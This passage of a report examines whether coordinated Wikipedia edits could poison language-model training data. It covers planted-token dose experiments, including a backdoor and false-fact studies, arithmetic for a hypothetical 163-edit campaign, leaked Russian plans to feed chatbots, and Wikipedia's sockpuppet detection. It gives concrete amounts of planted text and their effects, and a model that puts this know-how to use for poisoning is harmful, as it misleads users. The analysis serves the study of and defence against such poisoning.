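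Tian and Rizoiu changed the number and the wording separately to find out which part of the posts was responsible. When the passages gave the correct number, 24, but said "arrests for arson", 58% of answers claimed arson arrests. When the passages gave the wrong number, 183, but described the charges correctly, no answers did. An editor could therefore mislead a model by rewording a sentence and leaving its figures correct, and someone checking only the figures would miss the change.

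A quarter of the way through training, 22 of 48 replies about the number of charges gave 183, but by the end only three did. Many of the numbers that replaced it were also far too high, so the replies had more errors when the researchers checked whether each number was above 50 or 100. Models trained on neutral text made many of the same errors, so the false posts explain only some of them.

The false capitals were more durable. After 2,048 further updates on text that didn't mention the countries, the number of answers beginning with the false city had risen from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on true statements corrected the models much better, and in one study it restored the preference for the right capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons. But those models still chose the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than chance, while models that had never seen the false statements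 scored 88.4% after the same training. When the false statements had appeared beside the true ones instead of replacing them, most of the ability to play the game returned. That case is closer to what happens when somebody edits one source among many.

A correct source in the prompt can also hide what a model has learned. When the prompt explained the distinction between arson charges and other legal action, none of the bushfire models' 12 answers claimed arson arrests. The models' weights hadn't changed, so the claim could return without such a source in the prompt.

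### A worked dose: 163 edits

Suppose a group gets 163 edits making the same false claim into a snapshot. Each is 200 tokens long, or about 150 words, and the developer trains on the snapshot three times, roughly as OpenAI did with GPT-3. The model then sees:

163 × 200 × 3 = 97,800 false tokens

In a corpus of 6 trillion tokens, about the size of Olmo 3's main training stage, a rate of 0.001% would be 60 million tokens. The edits supply only about 100,000. In Graf and colleagues' largest experiment, which used 52 billion tokens, the same rate was 520,000 tokens, about five times as many as the edits supply. Their 260-million-parameter model received about 104,000 planted tokens, almost the same number as in this example, and its preference shifted by 6.5 points before instruction tuning and 4.2 after it.

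The 163 edits are far too few to teach a model false facts if what matters is false text's share of the training data, but they might have a small effect if what matters is the number of false texts. The next table compares the amount of false text behind each claim or behaviour in the experiments. Some figures are estimates that divide a study's total false text evenly among its claims.

| Experiment | Planted tokens | Share of training data | Result |
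| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Backdoor worked |
| Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion parameters | 520,000 | 0.001% | Preference rose 11.2 points, or 2.3 after tuning |
| Zhang and colleagues, beliefs | About 1 million | About 0.001% | Bias remained after later training |
| Churina and colleagues, all statements false | Up to 236,000 | About 1.9% | More than 55% of answers false |
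| Tian and Rizoiu, capitals, 1,000 statements | 24,000 to 60,000 | About 3% | False capital preferred in at least 95.8% of tests |
| Tian and Rizoiu, bushfire posts | 4,500 | 1.76% | Arson arrests claimed in 15 of 36 answers |
| 163 Wikipedia edits | 97,800 | 0.0000016% | Untested |

Some of these experiments changed factual answers with fewer tokens than the edits would supply, but the false text made up a far larger share of the training data. The lowest share for any belief or preference was about 0.001%. Only the backdoor experiment used a smaller share, which was still about 100 times that of the edits.

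To tell whether the number of false statements or their share of the training data matters more, researchers would need to plant the same number in training sets of different sizes while keeping the model the same. Souly and colleagues did this for a backdoor, but Zhang, Churina, Graf, Tian and their colleagues didn't do it for false facts. Such a test would also have to vary the number of true statements, because a larger corpus may add thousands of documents about the First World War but none about the Kelverton dam. The number of false statements might predict a model's answers well for obscure facts but poorly for famous ones.

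The rate might also matter because a model may forget a false fact between repetitions. If the 163 edits were spread evenly through 6 trillion tokens, they would appear 489 times, or about once every 12 billion tokens. In Souly and colleagues' largest model, planted documents appeared about once every billion tokens, and the model still learned the backdoor. It is unknown whether a model could retain a false fact across gaps 12 times as long.

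The example also favors the group, because Olmo 3's main stage used its Wikipedia text only 0.68 times on average, which would reduce the dose to about 22,000 tokens. Developers who save Wikipedia for a late stage increase the edits' share of the training text, but not by enough to match the experiments. In the Comma model's final stage, which used 40% of the available Wikimedia text, the edits would supply about 13,000 of 37.7 billion tokens. That is roughly 0.00003%, or about one-thirtieth of 0.001%.

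Most importantly, few subjects have room for 163 paragraphs making the same claim. The Kelverton company wants to change one sentence. If that sentence is 20 tokens long and is used three times in training, it would supply 60 false tokens. The lowest dose in Graf and colleagues' largest model was nearly 9,000 times larger. Mirror sites, translations and rewrites by other models could multiply the sentence, but matching even the bushfire experiment's 4,500 tokens would take 75 copies, each used three times. The false posts in that experiment were also a much larger share of the model's training text.

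## Whether real campaigns have aimed at or reached language models

Researchers planted all the false text in the dose experiments. Russian propagandists have made real plans to influence chatbots, but there is no good evidence that coordinated editing of Wikipedia has taught a model a false claim. Leaked files are the clearest evidence of intent, and nobody has measured whether the plans in them worked. The only study to trace a real group's Wikipedia edits into a model looked at accurate, sourced edits by animal welfare volunteers.

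Older sockpuppet networks probably gave language models no thought. Portland's alleged contractor removed criticism from AGRA's article in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

### A plan to clone Wikipedia

The Social Design Agency is a Moscow public relations firm that the US, the UK and the European Union have sanctioned for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files, dating from May 2023 to April 2026, about the firm's work.

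In a proposal from April 14, 2026, less than two months before an election in Armenia, planners outlined a reference site "cloned" from Wikipedia and optimised for search engines. Editors would monitor which pages attracted the most readers and add Russia-friendly claims to those. The site would also describe invented crimes by a leading politician. The planners thought it could reach 5,000 visitors a day within three months. Visitor numbers would not matter to someone writing only for a training corpus, so the planners were at least partly trying to reach people directly.

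In a plan for Germany dated January 15, the planners wrote that they had already created 200,000 web pages. They aimed to edit 100 articles a month for search engines and to use edited articles to "train" six AI platforms a month. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same project, an AI-driven "self-filling knowledge base" whose servers were already running.

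It is unclear what the planners meant by "train". An outside agency can't run OpenAI's or Google's training programs, but it could put pages where a chatbot's web search might find them, or paste articles into conversations with the chatbot. A monthly target fits retrieval better than pretraining, because developers decide when to train a new model and which text to use. Wikimedia Deutschland also interprets the plan as an attempt to influence retrieval. It thinks the aim is for chatbots to find the pages when people ask questions in German and to treat them as trustworthy, according to Ernicke in *Desinformation*.

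The files are probably genuine. European officials and researchers told Baker and Bengani that they believed the files were real, partly because some resembled agency documents disclosed in 2024. The two reporters also used historical internet records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the leaked screenshots had existed. Almost all of them shared one Russian IP address, which also appears in the files. However, most of the files have no agency logo, and Laine and colleagues note that many have no clear author, so some of the plans may have come from the Russian presidential administration.

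Even genuine plans can contain exaggerations. The agency's staff reported to officials who appear to have controlled its funding, so the staff had a reason to make their projects look large. One internal report credited more than 86 million views to a false story that the Ukrainian president had bought his mother a flat in Dubai. Accounts of the German plan also differ. Ernicke reports that about 500 falsified articles a month were to be fed to AI platforms, five times the number of edited articles that Baker and Bengani report.

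In June 2026, Wikimedia Deutschland knew of none of the agency's clone pages appearing in public. Later that month, Baker and Bengani reported finding three Wikipedia-style sites for Armenia, which a hosting company had recently suspended. One had a page on the Armenian diaspora that seems to copy the Russian Wikipedia's article but omit references to the end of the Soviet Union. The sites dated from January, three months before the proposal, so they may have been an earlier attempt or a separate project.

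Cloning Wikipedia avoids the hardest part of editing it, because volunteers can't revert changes on a site the agency controls. However, Wikipedia's official snapshots don't include the clone, so the clone's pages could reach a pretraining corpus only through a web crawl, as pages from mirror sites do. The well-written text copied from Wikipedia might help these pages pass the filters, but deduplication could then keep either the altered version or an accurate one.

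Russia already has a large altered copy of Wikipedia in Ruwiki, whose editors rewrote articles on subjects important to the Kremlin, for example to describe the 2022 massacre at Bucha in Ukraine as a "provocation". *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) compares Ruwiki with the original and classifies the main topics its editors manipulated. Ruwiki is openly Russian, while the agency apparently meant to hide who was behind its own sites.

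The leak is good evidence that people working with the Russian state wanted to influence AI answers and thought imitating Wikipedia would help. It is much weaker evidence that they were interested in pretraining, and none of these reports describes a plan to edit Wikipedia itself.

### Articles for chatbots to find

On November 10, 2026, hackers published files from the computers of John Mark Dougan, a former US police officer who fled to Russia in 2016 and runs a network of fake news sites. Bernhard (2026) writes in *Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront* that the German newsroom CORRECTIV checked samples of the files against other data. One person confirmed having sent Dougan an email that was in the leak.

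*Dougan-Leak* (Wannenmacher, 2026) summarises what several newsrooms found. Dougan had a program that used AI, instructed to write from a pro-Russian perspective, to fill more than 40 websites with thousands of articles. He mentioned 43,000 articles a month, his own figure, in a chat with Claude, which he used as a writing assistant. He hoped search engines would find the articles and AI systems would draw on them.

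Another file contained a request for Russian news archives to adapt a language model, but CORRECTIV couldn't establish whether Dougan had sent it. Adapting his own model would not change ChatGPT's or Gemini's answers. Wannenmacher concludes there is no proof Dougan altered any well-known chatbot.

These reports contain no mention of Wikipedia editing. Dougan could publish on his own sites as often as he liked, without having to satisfy volunteer editors as he would on Wikipedia. For someone who wants a chatbot to find an article next week, running a fake newspaper may be easier than maintaining sockpuppets for years.

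### Wikipedia's links to the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of hundreds of websites that republish pro-Kremlin news, much of it machine-translated. In March 2025, *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reported 1,907 links to these sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, produced the report with the Finnish company CheckFirst. The Russian edition had 922 of the links and the Ukrainian edition 580, together 79% of the total, while the English edition had 133.

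Editors added the links much faster after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The researchers thought some of this was strategic, because the links surged in certain months and appeared in biographies of the same people in several languages. But they didn't identify who added the links.

Ordinary editing could produce the same patterns. Volunteers writing about a war need recent sources, so they add more links when there is more news. Someone who translates a biography may also copy its footnotes, which would put the same links in several editions. The most frequently linked site looked like a local Crimean news site, so an editor could have used it without knowing who ran it.

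The Ukrainian articles are particularly hard to explain as pro-Kremlin editing, because many were about Russian military losses and they used words such as "invasion" and "war". People who link to a propaganda site also don't always agree with it. DFRLab examined 153 fact-checking notes on the social network X that cited the Pravda network and found that about 70 explicitly called the content fake or fabricated.

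The links may affect a language model less than a reader. Programs that extract an article's text for training often discard its footnotes, so the address of the Pravda site might never reach the training data. Any false claim that an editor had taken from the site and put in the article's text would still be included. DFRLab counted the links but did not measure how many of the sentences they supported were false.

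The researchers also prompted ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini about the network's content. None warned users about the network or refused to direct them to it, even though some of the sources they listed described it as an information operation. Gemini repeated an unverified claim that EU leaders had rejected a proposal for military aid to Ukraine in 2025. The chatbots were listing web sources and discussing recent news, so they were probably looking these claims up, which makes the test poor evidence that the network had affected their training.

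### Estonian birthplaces

In December 2025, a Wikipedia user called "Gigman" spent long hours changing the birthplaces in English-language biographies of Estonians from Estonia to the "Estonian Soviet Socialist Republic". The Estonian journalist Ronald Liive counted more than 600 affected articles about people born between 1940 and 1991, including one about Kaja Kallas, Estonia's former prime minister. In *Pro-Russian Narratives Target Wikipedia, Marking a Dangerous Trend for AI Chatbot Data*, an article for a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, Frolova (2026) writes that Le Monde reported the dispute in January 2026.

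The Soviet Union occupied Estonia in 1940, and Estonia does not accept that it ever legally became a Soviet republic. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian disinformation, argues that the new wording supports the Kremlin's claim that the Baltic states joined voluntarily. It also criticises page protection, because administrators sometimes locked the article on Kallas with disputed wording in place, which prevented corrections.

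Liive called the edits "an attempt to rewrite our history and culture". The Wikimedia Foundation replied that volunteers had reached a consensus on the changes over six weeks. A consensus doesn't rule out a political motive, but Frolova reports no evidence of sockpuppets, coordination outside Wikipedia, or a connection between Gigman and the Russian state.

The link to AI is even more speculative. Critics worry about the edits partly because developers train models on Wikipedia, but that possible consequence is not evidence of why Gigman made them. A volunteer who cares about historical place names could make the same 600 changes without considering language models.

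Even so, the edits put similar wording in hundreds of articles, which few editors manage to do. If each new birthplace is about ten tokens long, 600 of them would supply roughly 6,000 tokens every time a model trained on the snapshot, compared with 20 from the Kelverton company's single sentence. But each birthplace concerns a different person, so the repetition would strengthen a general association between Estonia and the Soviet Union more than any individual fact.

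### What retrieval can explain

In November 2026, researchers at the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence published a much larger test of AI answers, which Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) summarises. Over ten weeks, they asked four AI applications, including Claude and Gemini, 54 questions in three languages about Latvia's October parliamentary election, and analysed 18,263 answers.

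| Language of the question | Answers citing a source owned or influenced by a hostile state | Answers citing a source directly owned by one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4% | 1.4% |

Retrieval can explain these differences without any poisoned training data. A web search in Russian is likely to return more Russian state media than a search in Latvian, so an application that cites what it finds is likely to cite more state media when the question is in Russian. The election was also too recent for the models to have learned much about it in training.

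The percentages are about sources, so they don't measure how many answers were false. An application might cite a Russian state news agency for a correct date, or to report what the Russian government claimed. A test of what the models learned in training would need questions about older events, with web search turned off.

### 125 edits about animal welfare

Brazilek and colleagues used methods that examine a model's learning directly, so retrieval can't explain their results. They studied the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose coalition of volunteers who have made 125 edits to 115 Wikipedia pages, adding material about animal welfare to articles on subjects such as fast-food chains, supermarkets and politicians. The group resembles a brigade, but the study describes its edits as factual, sourced and compliant with Wikipedia's rules.

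The researchers used two data attribution methods, which estimate how much particular training documents influence a model. Both use gradients, each of which is the full set of small adjustments to a model's internal numbers that would make a given text more probable.

The first method, TrackStar, compares the gradient for a document with the gradient for a question. In simplified form:

Score = similarity between gradient(document) and gradient(question)

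The question "Did an earthquake destroy the Kelverton dam?" would probably have a similar gradient to a paragraph about an earthquake at Kelverton. Training on the paragraph would therefore also make the question's words more probable, so the paragraph would get a high score. A paragraph about the dam's visitor centre would probably score lower.

Brazilek and colleagues applied TrackStar to Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They took 36 sections on animal welfare from 31 of the edited pages and paired each with another section of the same article, such as a company's history. They then ranked the 72 sections by their scores for each of 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 general questions about the same companies and people.

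Half the sections were about animal welfare, so a random ranking would put them in half of the top places. They took 68% of the top five places for the animal welfare questions and 51.7% for the general ones. For the animal welfare questions, their share fell slightly to 66.6% of the top ten and 63.7% of the top 15.

The second method, MAGIC, estimates what would happen if a document were missing from the training data. It uses the model's loss, a number that is lower when the model predicts text better:

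Influence of a document ≈ loss on a question without the document − loss with it

Suppose a model's loss on a question about Kelverton is 2.00, and would have been 2.05 if it had never seen the paragraph about the earthquake. The paragraph's influence is then 0.05. Measuring influence directly would mean retraining the model for every document. MAGIC instead saves the model's state at each step of a single training run and works backwards through the steps to estimate the influence.

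For this test, the researchers fine-tuned a smaller Meta model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 236 documents, half of them passages from the group's edits and half random passages from Wikipedia. They repeated the training five times with the documents in different orders. Each time, the ten documents with the most influence on the animal welfare questions all came from the group's edits. For the general questions, between four and six of the top ten did, about what chance would produce.

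To check MAGIC's accuracy, the researchers left out five subsets of documents in turn in each of ten runs and compared the results with MAGIC's estimates. The rankings matched perfectly in every run. A perfect match for five subsets has only a 1 in 120 chance of happening by luck, so ten in a row is strong evidence that MAGIC correctly estimated the effect of removing documents from this small training set.

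Finally, the researchers trained one copy of the model on the group's passages and another on the random ones. They measured each copy's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing between.

| Text | Original model | Trained on animal welfare edits | Trained on random Wikipedia text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal welfare edits | 11.9 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
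| Random Wikipedia text | 15.5 | 16.1 | 11.4 |

The copy trained on the group's edits had 32% lower perplexity on animal welfare text than the other copy and 29% lower perplexity than the original model.

### Did the edits matter, or only the subject?

These results show that a model trained on passages about animal welfare gets better at predicting text about animal welfare, which would probably be true whoever had written the passages. For MAGIC, the comparison was with random pieces of Wikipedia, so a passage about a supermarket's eggs might have been compared with one about a battleship. It isn't surprising that the passage about eggs had more influence on a question about the supermarket's animal welfare policy.

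Brazilek and colleagues compared the edits with random passages because they thought earlier versions of the same articles would overlap too much with the edits and make any difference harder to see. They also argue that writing quality doesn't explain the difference, since better-written passages should have had more influence on the general questions too. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the difference came from the group's edits in particular or from their subject. The researchers acknowledge that animal welfare text by other writers would be a better comparison.

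TrackStar's comparison was stronger because both sections in a pair came from the same article, but only one of them was about animal welfare, so subject could still have affected the scores. If subject alone explained the scores, sections on company history and store locations might be expected to rank highest for the general questions. They took only about half of the top places, possibly because many of those questions had no section that answered them. A newly written, unpublished paragraph could also get a high score, so TrackStar doesn't test whether Llama 3.1 was originally trained on the edits.

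A more basic problem is that some of the 32% improvement in perplexity may come from the model memorising the passages. The study's abstract describes the animal welfare text as "held-out", meaning the model hadn't trained on it, but the methods section describes testing each copy on the same two sets of passages used for training and mentions no separate test set. The copy trained on random text also improved by a similar amount on its own passages, so there is no sign that the group's edits were unusually easy to learn.

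The example queries in the study's appendix are questions and search phrases such as "Restaurant F animal welfare", with no answers attached, so MAGIC apparently measured how well the model predicted the wording of the queries. A model could become better at predicting questions about hens without changing its answers. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure what a chatbot says in conversation.

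The edits that repeatedly ranked highest contained specific commitments, dates and organisations, such as a supermarket's promise to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027. Short statements of a politician's views tended to rank lower. This might mean models learn more from concrete detail, but many of the questions were about company policies, which would favour passages that described them.

The researchers disclose their affiliations with animal welfare organisations, and one of them belongs to the group whose edits they studied. They present Wikipedia editing as a cheap way for advocates to influence AI. Their interest in the result doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it is a reason to want an independent test of their much broader claim that the 125 edits have already shaped the models millions of people use.

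### The dilution estimate

That claim depends on how much the effect weakens in a large corpus. Brazilek and colleagues assume that a document's influence is proportional to the number of times the model trains on it, divided by the total amount of training data. They compare a corpus of 15 trillion tokens with one of 1 trillion. They then assume that developers give Wikipedia three times its normal weight and go through it three times:

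15 trillion / (3 × 3 × 1 trillion) ≈ 1.7

By this estimate, the edits' influence would fall by a factor of only 1.7. Their final estimate, which allows for other uncertainties, is a factor of two to five.

The trillion tokens in this calculation are meant to represent the small model's original training. But the effects in the MAGIC and perplexity tests came from fine-tuning on 236 documents, half of which were the group's edits. If the documents averaged 300 tokens each, the fine-tuning data came to about 71,000 tokens. Putting that figure into the same formula gives:

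15 trillion / (3 × 3 × 71,000) ≈ 23 million

The assumption about Wikipedia's weight is also generous. Giving a source three times its normal weight usually means training on it three times, so multiplying by three twice may double-count the repetition. With Olmo 3's average of 0.68 passes instead of nine, the factor would be about 310 million.

Neither figure is a forecast of the real effect, because influence may not shrink in proportion to the size of the corpus, and the effect of Souly and colleagues' backdoors didn't shrink that way. But if the researchers' own formula is right, their experiment can't support a factor of two to five.

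They also argue that other sources would reinforce the edits, because newspapers and campaign groups report the same promises about eggs and hens. This is plausible for accurate edits, but the overlap makes Wikipedia's contribution harder to isolate, since a model might have learned the same facts from the newspapers.

The study also doesn't compare the dates of the edits with the dates of commercial models' training data, so some edits may be too recent for those models to have learned from them.

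### How known hoaxes could provide a test

Researchers could test more directly whether false text on Wikipedia affects a model by using hoaxes that editors have already found. They could choose hoaxes that were live when a developer took its snapshot of Wikipedia, then ask the trained model about them with retrieval off. No one appears to have published such a test.

An obscure hoax that editors deleted without publicity would be a better test case than "Jar'Edo Wens" or Zhemao's silver mine. Journalists wrote about both, so a model may have learned that they were hoaxes. If a model did describe "Jar'Edo Wens" as a real god, it might have learned this from the nonfiction book that repeated the claim. Olmo 3 would be a suitable model because its developers used a known snapshot from March 2023 and published the training data, which researchers could search for other copies of the hoax.

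The test would also need invented subjects that had never appeared on Wikipedia, because models sometimes give confident answers about things that don't exist. A fluent description of a fake popcorn entrepreneur therefore wouldn't prove that the model had been trained on the hoax. Better evidence would be the model assigning a higher probability to the hoax's particular details, such as a birth in Cairo, than to equally plausible alternatives. Researchers could then repeat the test on a model trained on a snapshot from before the hoax existed. If only the newer model gave those details a higher probability, and no other source in its training data contained them, the hoax would be the most likely explanation.

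## How Wikipedia finds coordinated accounts

Developers mostly accept Wikipedia's text as it is, so they depend on its volunteers to remove planted text before a snapshot is taken. Volunteers and programs first check individual edits, which works well against vandalism. To find a coordinated group, editors usually have to compare accounts and work out whether the same person runs them.

### Checks on a single edit

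The earliest check happens before an edit goes live. Volunteers write rules called edit filters, and Wikipedia's software compares each new edit with them. A filter might look for a new account deleting most of an article, or for a phrase that a blocked user keeps adding, but filters can't catch a pattern that nobody has written a rule for. When an edit matches a filter, the software stops the edit, warns the editor or adds a tag that other volunteers can see, depending on the filter.

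ClueBot NG, a program that volunteers run on English Wikipedia, checks new edits and reverts those it classifies as vandalism, often within seconds. Its developers trained it on edits that people had labelled as vandalism or as acceptable. They also limit how often it may revert good edits, so it leaves doubtful cases to people.

Other models score each edit, and volunteers decide what to do. An older Wikimedia service, ORES, estimated how likely an edit was to be damaging and whether the editor had meant well. Its successors estimate how likely volunteers are to revert the edit. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes one such system, which covers 47 languages and uses a language model to help assess the text. This system was more accurate than ORES and less biased against some groups of editors.

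Revert-risk models learn from volunteers' past decisions. If a false sentence stayed in an article because nobody recognised it as false, the edit that added it is labelled as good in the training data. The model is therefore likely to miss the kinds of falsehood that people miss.

The models may also work less well in underrepresented languages. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), which describes a similar model for Wikimedia's database Wikidata, warns of this and cautions against relying too heavily on automated detection. A similar weakness on Wikipedia would leave small language editions more exposed, and the network promoting David Woodard created many of its articles there.

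Patrollers look through a feed of recent changes, which they can sort by these scores. Editors can also put articles on a watchlist, which shows them every change to those pages. A patroller checks many subjects quickly, whereas someone watching a single article may know a lot about it.

The edit that adds the false sentence about the Kelverton dam contains no swear words, deletes very little and cites an engineering journal. Filters and scoring models would probably let it through, and so might a patroller who spends ten seconds on it. An engineer who has the article on a watchlist is much more likely to object, but an obscure article may not have an engineer watching it.

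*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) tests AI agents on Wikipedia cases in which the text alone isn't enough to judge an edit. In one, an account linked to a pharmaceutical company changes a sourced antitrust fine into a "negotiated agreement". The new wording is plausible, and the best clue is who made the edit. In another, three accounts edit the same safety-critical article within a short period, and the agent has to notice that they behave alike. The paper also includes a false alarm, in which a program flags an accurate, well-sourced edit and the right decision is to leave the edit alone.

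### A public investigation

Anyone who suspects that one person is misusing several accounts can request a sockpuppet investigation. The request must include evidence, usually links to particular edits, and clearly explain how it connects the accounts. An administrator, or a volunteer clerk who helps manage the cases, then compares the accounts' behaviour.

According to *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (Solorio, Hasan and Mizan, 2013), typical evidence includes which articles the accounts edit, when they edit them and how they vote in disagreements. Small writing habits can also help. In one of the paper's cases, two accounts both left out the space after a full stop.

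One shared habit proves little, but several uncommon ones can be convincing. Suppose 1 in 50 editors leaves out that space and 1 in 100 edits articles about dams. If the two habits are unrelated, only about 1 in 5,000 editors has both:

1/50 × 1/100 = 1/5,000

The calculation fails if the habits are related. People who edit articles about dams are more likely to edit articles about earthquakes and concrete, so when two accounts share all three interests, that is much weaker evidence that one person runs both than multiplying the separate rates would suggest. Administrators have to judge how strong the evidence is without knowing most of the rates.

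If the behaviour is obvious and disruptive, administrators can block the accounts without a technical check, according to Wikipedia's guide to filing sockpuppet cases. Suspicions about an administrator go to the Arbitration Committee instead.

On December 11, 2025, the investigations page had a backlog of 80 open reports, the oldest almost four months old. A volunteer had already finished the technical comparison in 35 of them. Editors can revert suspicious edits while a report is open, but any text they leave in place can enter several monthly snapshots.

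*How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that editors have identified almost 28,000 people or groups deceptively running two or more accounts. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) put the figure at 19,395 in March 2021. If both sources counted the same way, editors have identified about 1,500 more a year since then. These totals include only the people and groups editors have caught, so a rise could mean more sockpuppetry, better detection or both.

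### What CheckUser can show

When the accounts' behaviour is inconclusive, an investigator can ask for a comparison of their technical data, which only a small group of trusted editors called CheckUsers can make. English Wikipedia had 49 CheckUsers in 2023, compared with 909 administrators, according to *Detecting Sockpuppet Accounts in Wikipedia* (Mielinytė, 2023), an undergraduate research project at the University of Edinburgh.

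The CheckUser tool can list the IP addresses an account has used, or all the accounts that have edited from one address. According to the manual on Meta-Wiki, Wikimedia's coordination site, it can also show information that browsers send, such as browser type and device details. The tool can reveal that an account emailed another user through Wikipedia, but it hides the recipient.

Wikimedia's CheckUser policy sets a 90-day storage period for the tool's data, so CheckUser is much less useful against a campaign that lasts for years. The tool also logs its users' searches, so others can look for misuse.

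CheckUsers may not search through accounts just to see what turns up, and on English Wikipedia they need clear behavioural evidence before they run a check. They refuse requests from editors who want a check to prove their own innocence, and they almost never publicly reveal which IP address a named account has used. Some editors could face serious consequences if a government or employer identified them.

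A match is stronger evidence when fewer people share the same details. Suppose three accounts defend the earthquake sentence on the Kelverton article's talk page. If all three use one home internet connection and the same unusual browser, the same person probably runs them, although they could belong to different members of a family. If they share only a university network and a popular phone model, they could belong to three students who have never met.

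Accounts may still belong to the same person even if CheckUsers find no match between them. CheckUsers therefore report how likely a connection is, and administrators consider the result alongside the accounts' behaviour, as they did in the 4hgoat case.

Even a certain match would show only that the accounts used the same equipment, not whether the person using it worked for the Kelverton company. CheckUser also wouldn't find the mailing list of a brigade whose members use separate connections.

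### From IP addresses to temporary accounts

English Wikipedia switched to temporary accounts for logged-out editors on November 4, 2025, after more than 1,000 other Wikimedia sites had done so. Before that, a reader could look up a logged-out editor's IP address and sometimes learn that an edit came from a government office or a company's network.

Wikipedia made the change to protect editors' privacy and safety, particularly in countries where editing can lead to political persecution, according to its temporary accounts page. Editors who can still see IP addresses may disclose some information if enforcement requires it, but they may not link a temporary account to its address in a public block notice, according to Open Terms Archive's *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses*.

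Journalists and other outsiders have lost more of their ability to trace coordinated accounts than Wikipedia's own investigators have. Grnrchst's account of the Woodard network included many edits from proxy IP addresses, and those addresses were visible in the public edit histories. Someone without special permission could not trace a new network in the same way.

The introduction of temporary accounts does not seem to have disrupted blocking in the first weeks. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* compares the 30 days ending on October 31, 2025 with the 30 days starting on November 13. It covers English and Spanish Wikipedia, Wikidata and the media library Wikimedia Commons, and includes data from the same dates in earlier years.

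The analysis found no significant change in the number of edits, new registrations or blocks. IP blocks made up a smaller share of all blocks, probably because administrators could now block the temporary account instead. But most blocks are unrelated to organised campaigns, so a steady number of blocks is only weak evidence that sockpuppet networks are as easy to find as before. Any effect on investigations of long-running groups would also take more than 30 days to appear.

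### Programs that link accounts

Researchers have tried to automate the comparison of behaviour since at least 2013. Most of their programs are classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to sort new ones into groups. Precision is the share of the program's accusations that are correct, and recall is the share of the real sockpuppets that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

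A program with 90% precision and 50% recall has an F1 score of about 64%, which is lower than the ordinary average of 70% because F1 penalises a large gap between the two.

Solorio and colleagues tested a program that detects sockpuppets by comparing features of the writing in comments on talk pages, where editors write more freely than in articles. The 623 cases consisted of 305 that administrators had confirmed, 105 that they had rejected and 213 pairs of editors whom nobody had accused. The program reached an F1 score of 73%. The rejected cases made the test more realistic, because those accounts had looked suspicious enough for someone to report them.

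In *Automated Detection of Sockpuppet Accounts in Wikipedia*, Sakib and Spezzano (2022) used both accounts' editing activity and the meaning of their contributions to detect sockpuppets. Their data contained 17,000 confirmed sockpuppets, and the method had an F1 score of 82%.

Niverthi and colleagues studied ban evasion, in which someone opens a new account after administrators block the old one. They collected 8,551 pairs of old and new accounts from confirmed sockpuppet groups. Half of the new accounts appeared within about five days of the block. The researchers used Jaccard similarity, which Dolma 3's developers also used to compare the text of web pages, to measure the overlap between the pages that the two accounts had edited.

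Suppose an account edited ten pages before its block, and its replacement edited five, including three of the same pages. The two accounts edited 12 different pages, so their overlap is 3/12, or 0.25. The overlap averaged 0.12 for real pairs of a blocked account and its replacement, and 0.0001 for pairs that matched a blocked account with an unrelated malicious one. The accounts in real pairs also used more of the same words in their edit summaries and article text.

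The classifier used shared pages, language and timing. After a new account's first three edits, the classifier could distinguish evaders from harmless newcomers with an AUC of 0.85. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen evader higher than a randomly chosen account from the other group, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.90 for distinguishing evaders from other malicious accounts using their whole editing record. Timing alone was no better than chance in the three-edit test.

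In another test, the program received an account known to be evading a block and had to find the same person's earlier account. It ranked the right account in its top five 99.2% of the time, but it had only about 50 candidates to choose from in each case, and the right account was always among them. A real investigator may have to consider far more blocked accounts, and the suspect may never have had an account before.

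### Learning one editor's habits

Earlier programs mostly looked for traits that sockpuppets have in common. But a company employee promoting a dam builder and a teenager inventing film awards may share no traits beyond running several accounts. In *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, Raszewski and De Kock (2025) instead trained a model to learn the habits of each group of accounts from a small number of edits.

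The study collected data on 23,610 investigations and used the 13,549 that had enough edits. For each one, the model received the summaries and article titles of edits by the group's most active account, mixed with those of other people's edits to the same articles in the same period. Its task was then to identify edits by the group's remaining accounts. This resembles a real investigation, which often starts with one account that editors know well.

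The researchers used 12,194 investigations to find a good starting point for learning. For each one, they copied the shared model and trained the copy on that group's edits, then moved the shared model part of the way towards the copy:

new shared model = old shared model + 0.2 × (trained copy − old shared model)

If one of the shared model's parameters was 1.0 and training changed it to 1.5 in the copy, the shared model's value became 1.1. After thousands of such steps, the shared model needed relatively little training to adapt to a group it had not been trained on.

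On the other 1,355 investigations, the method reached an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for the same kind of model without this preparation. A model that first trained on all the groups together reached only 0.63. This suggests that sockpuppets have little style in common, at least in their edit summaries, although the researchers note that their task was also harder than earlier ones.

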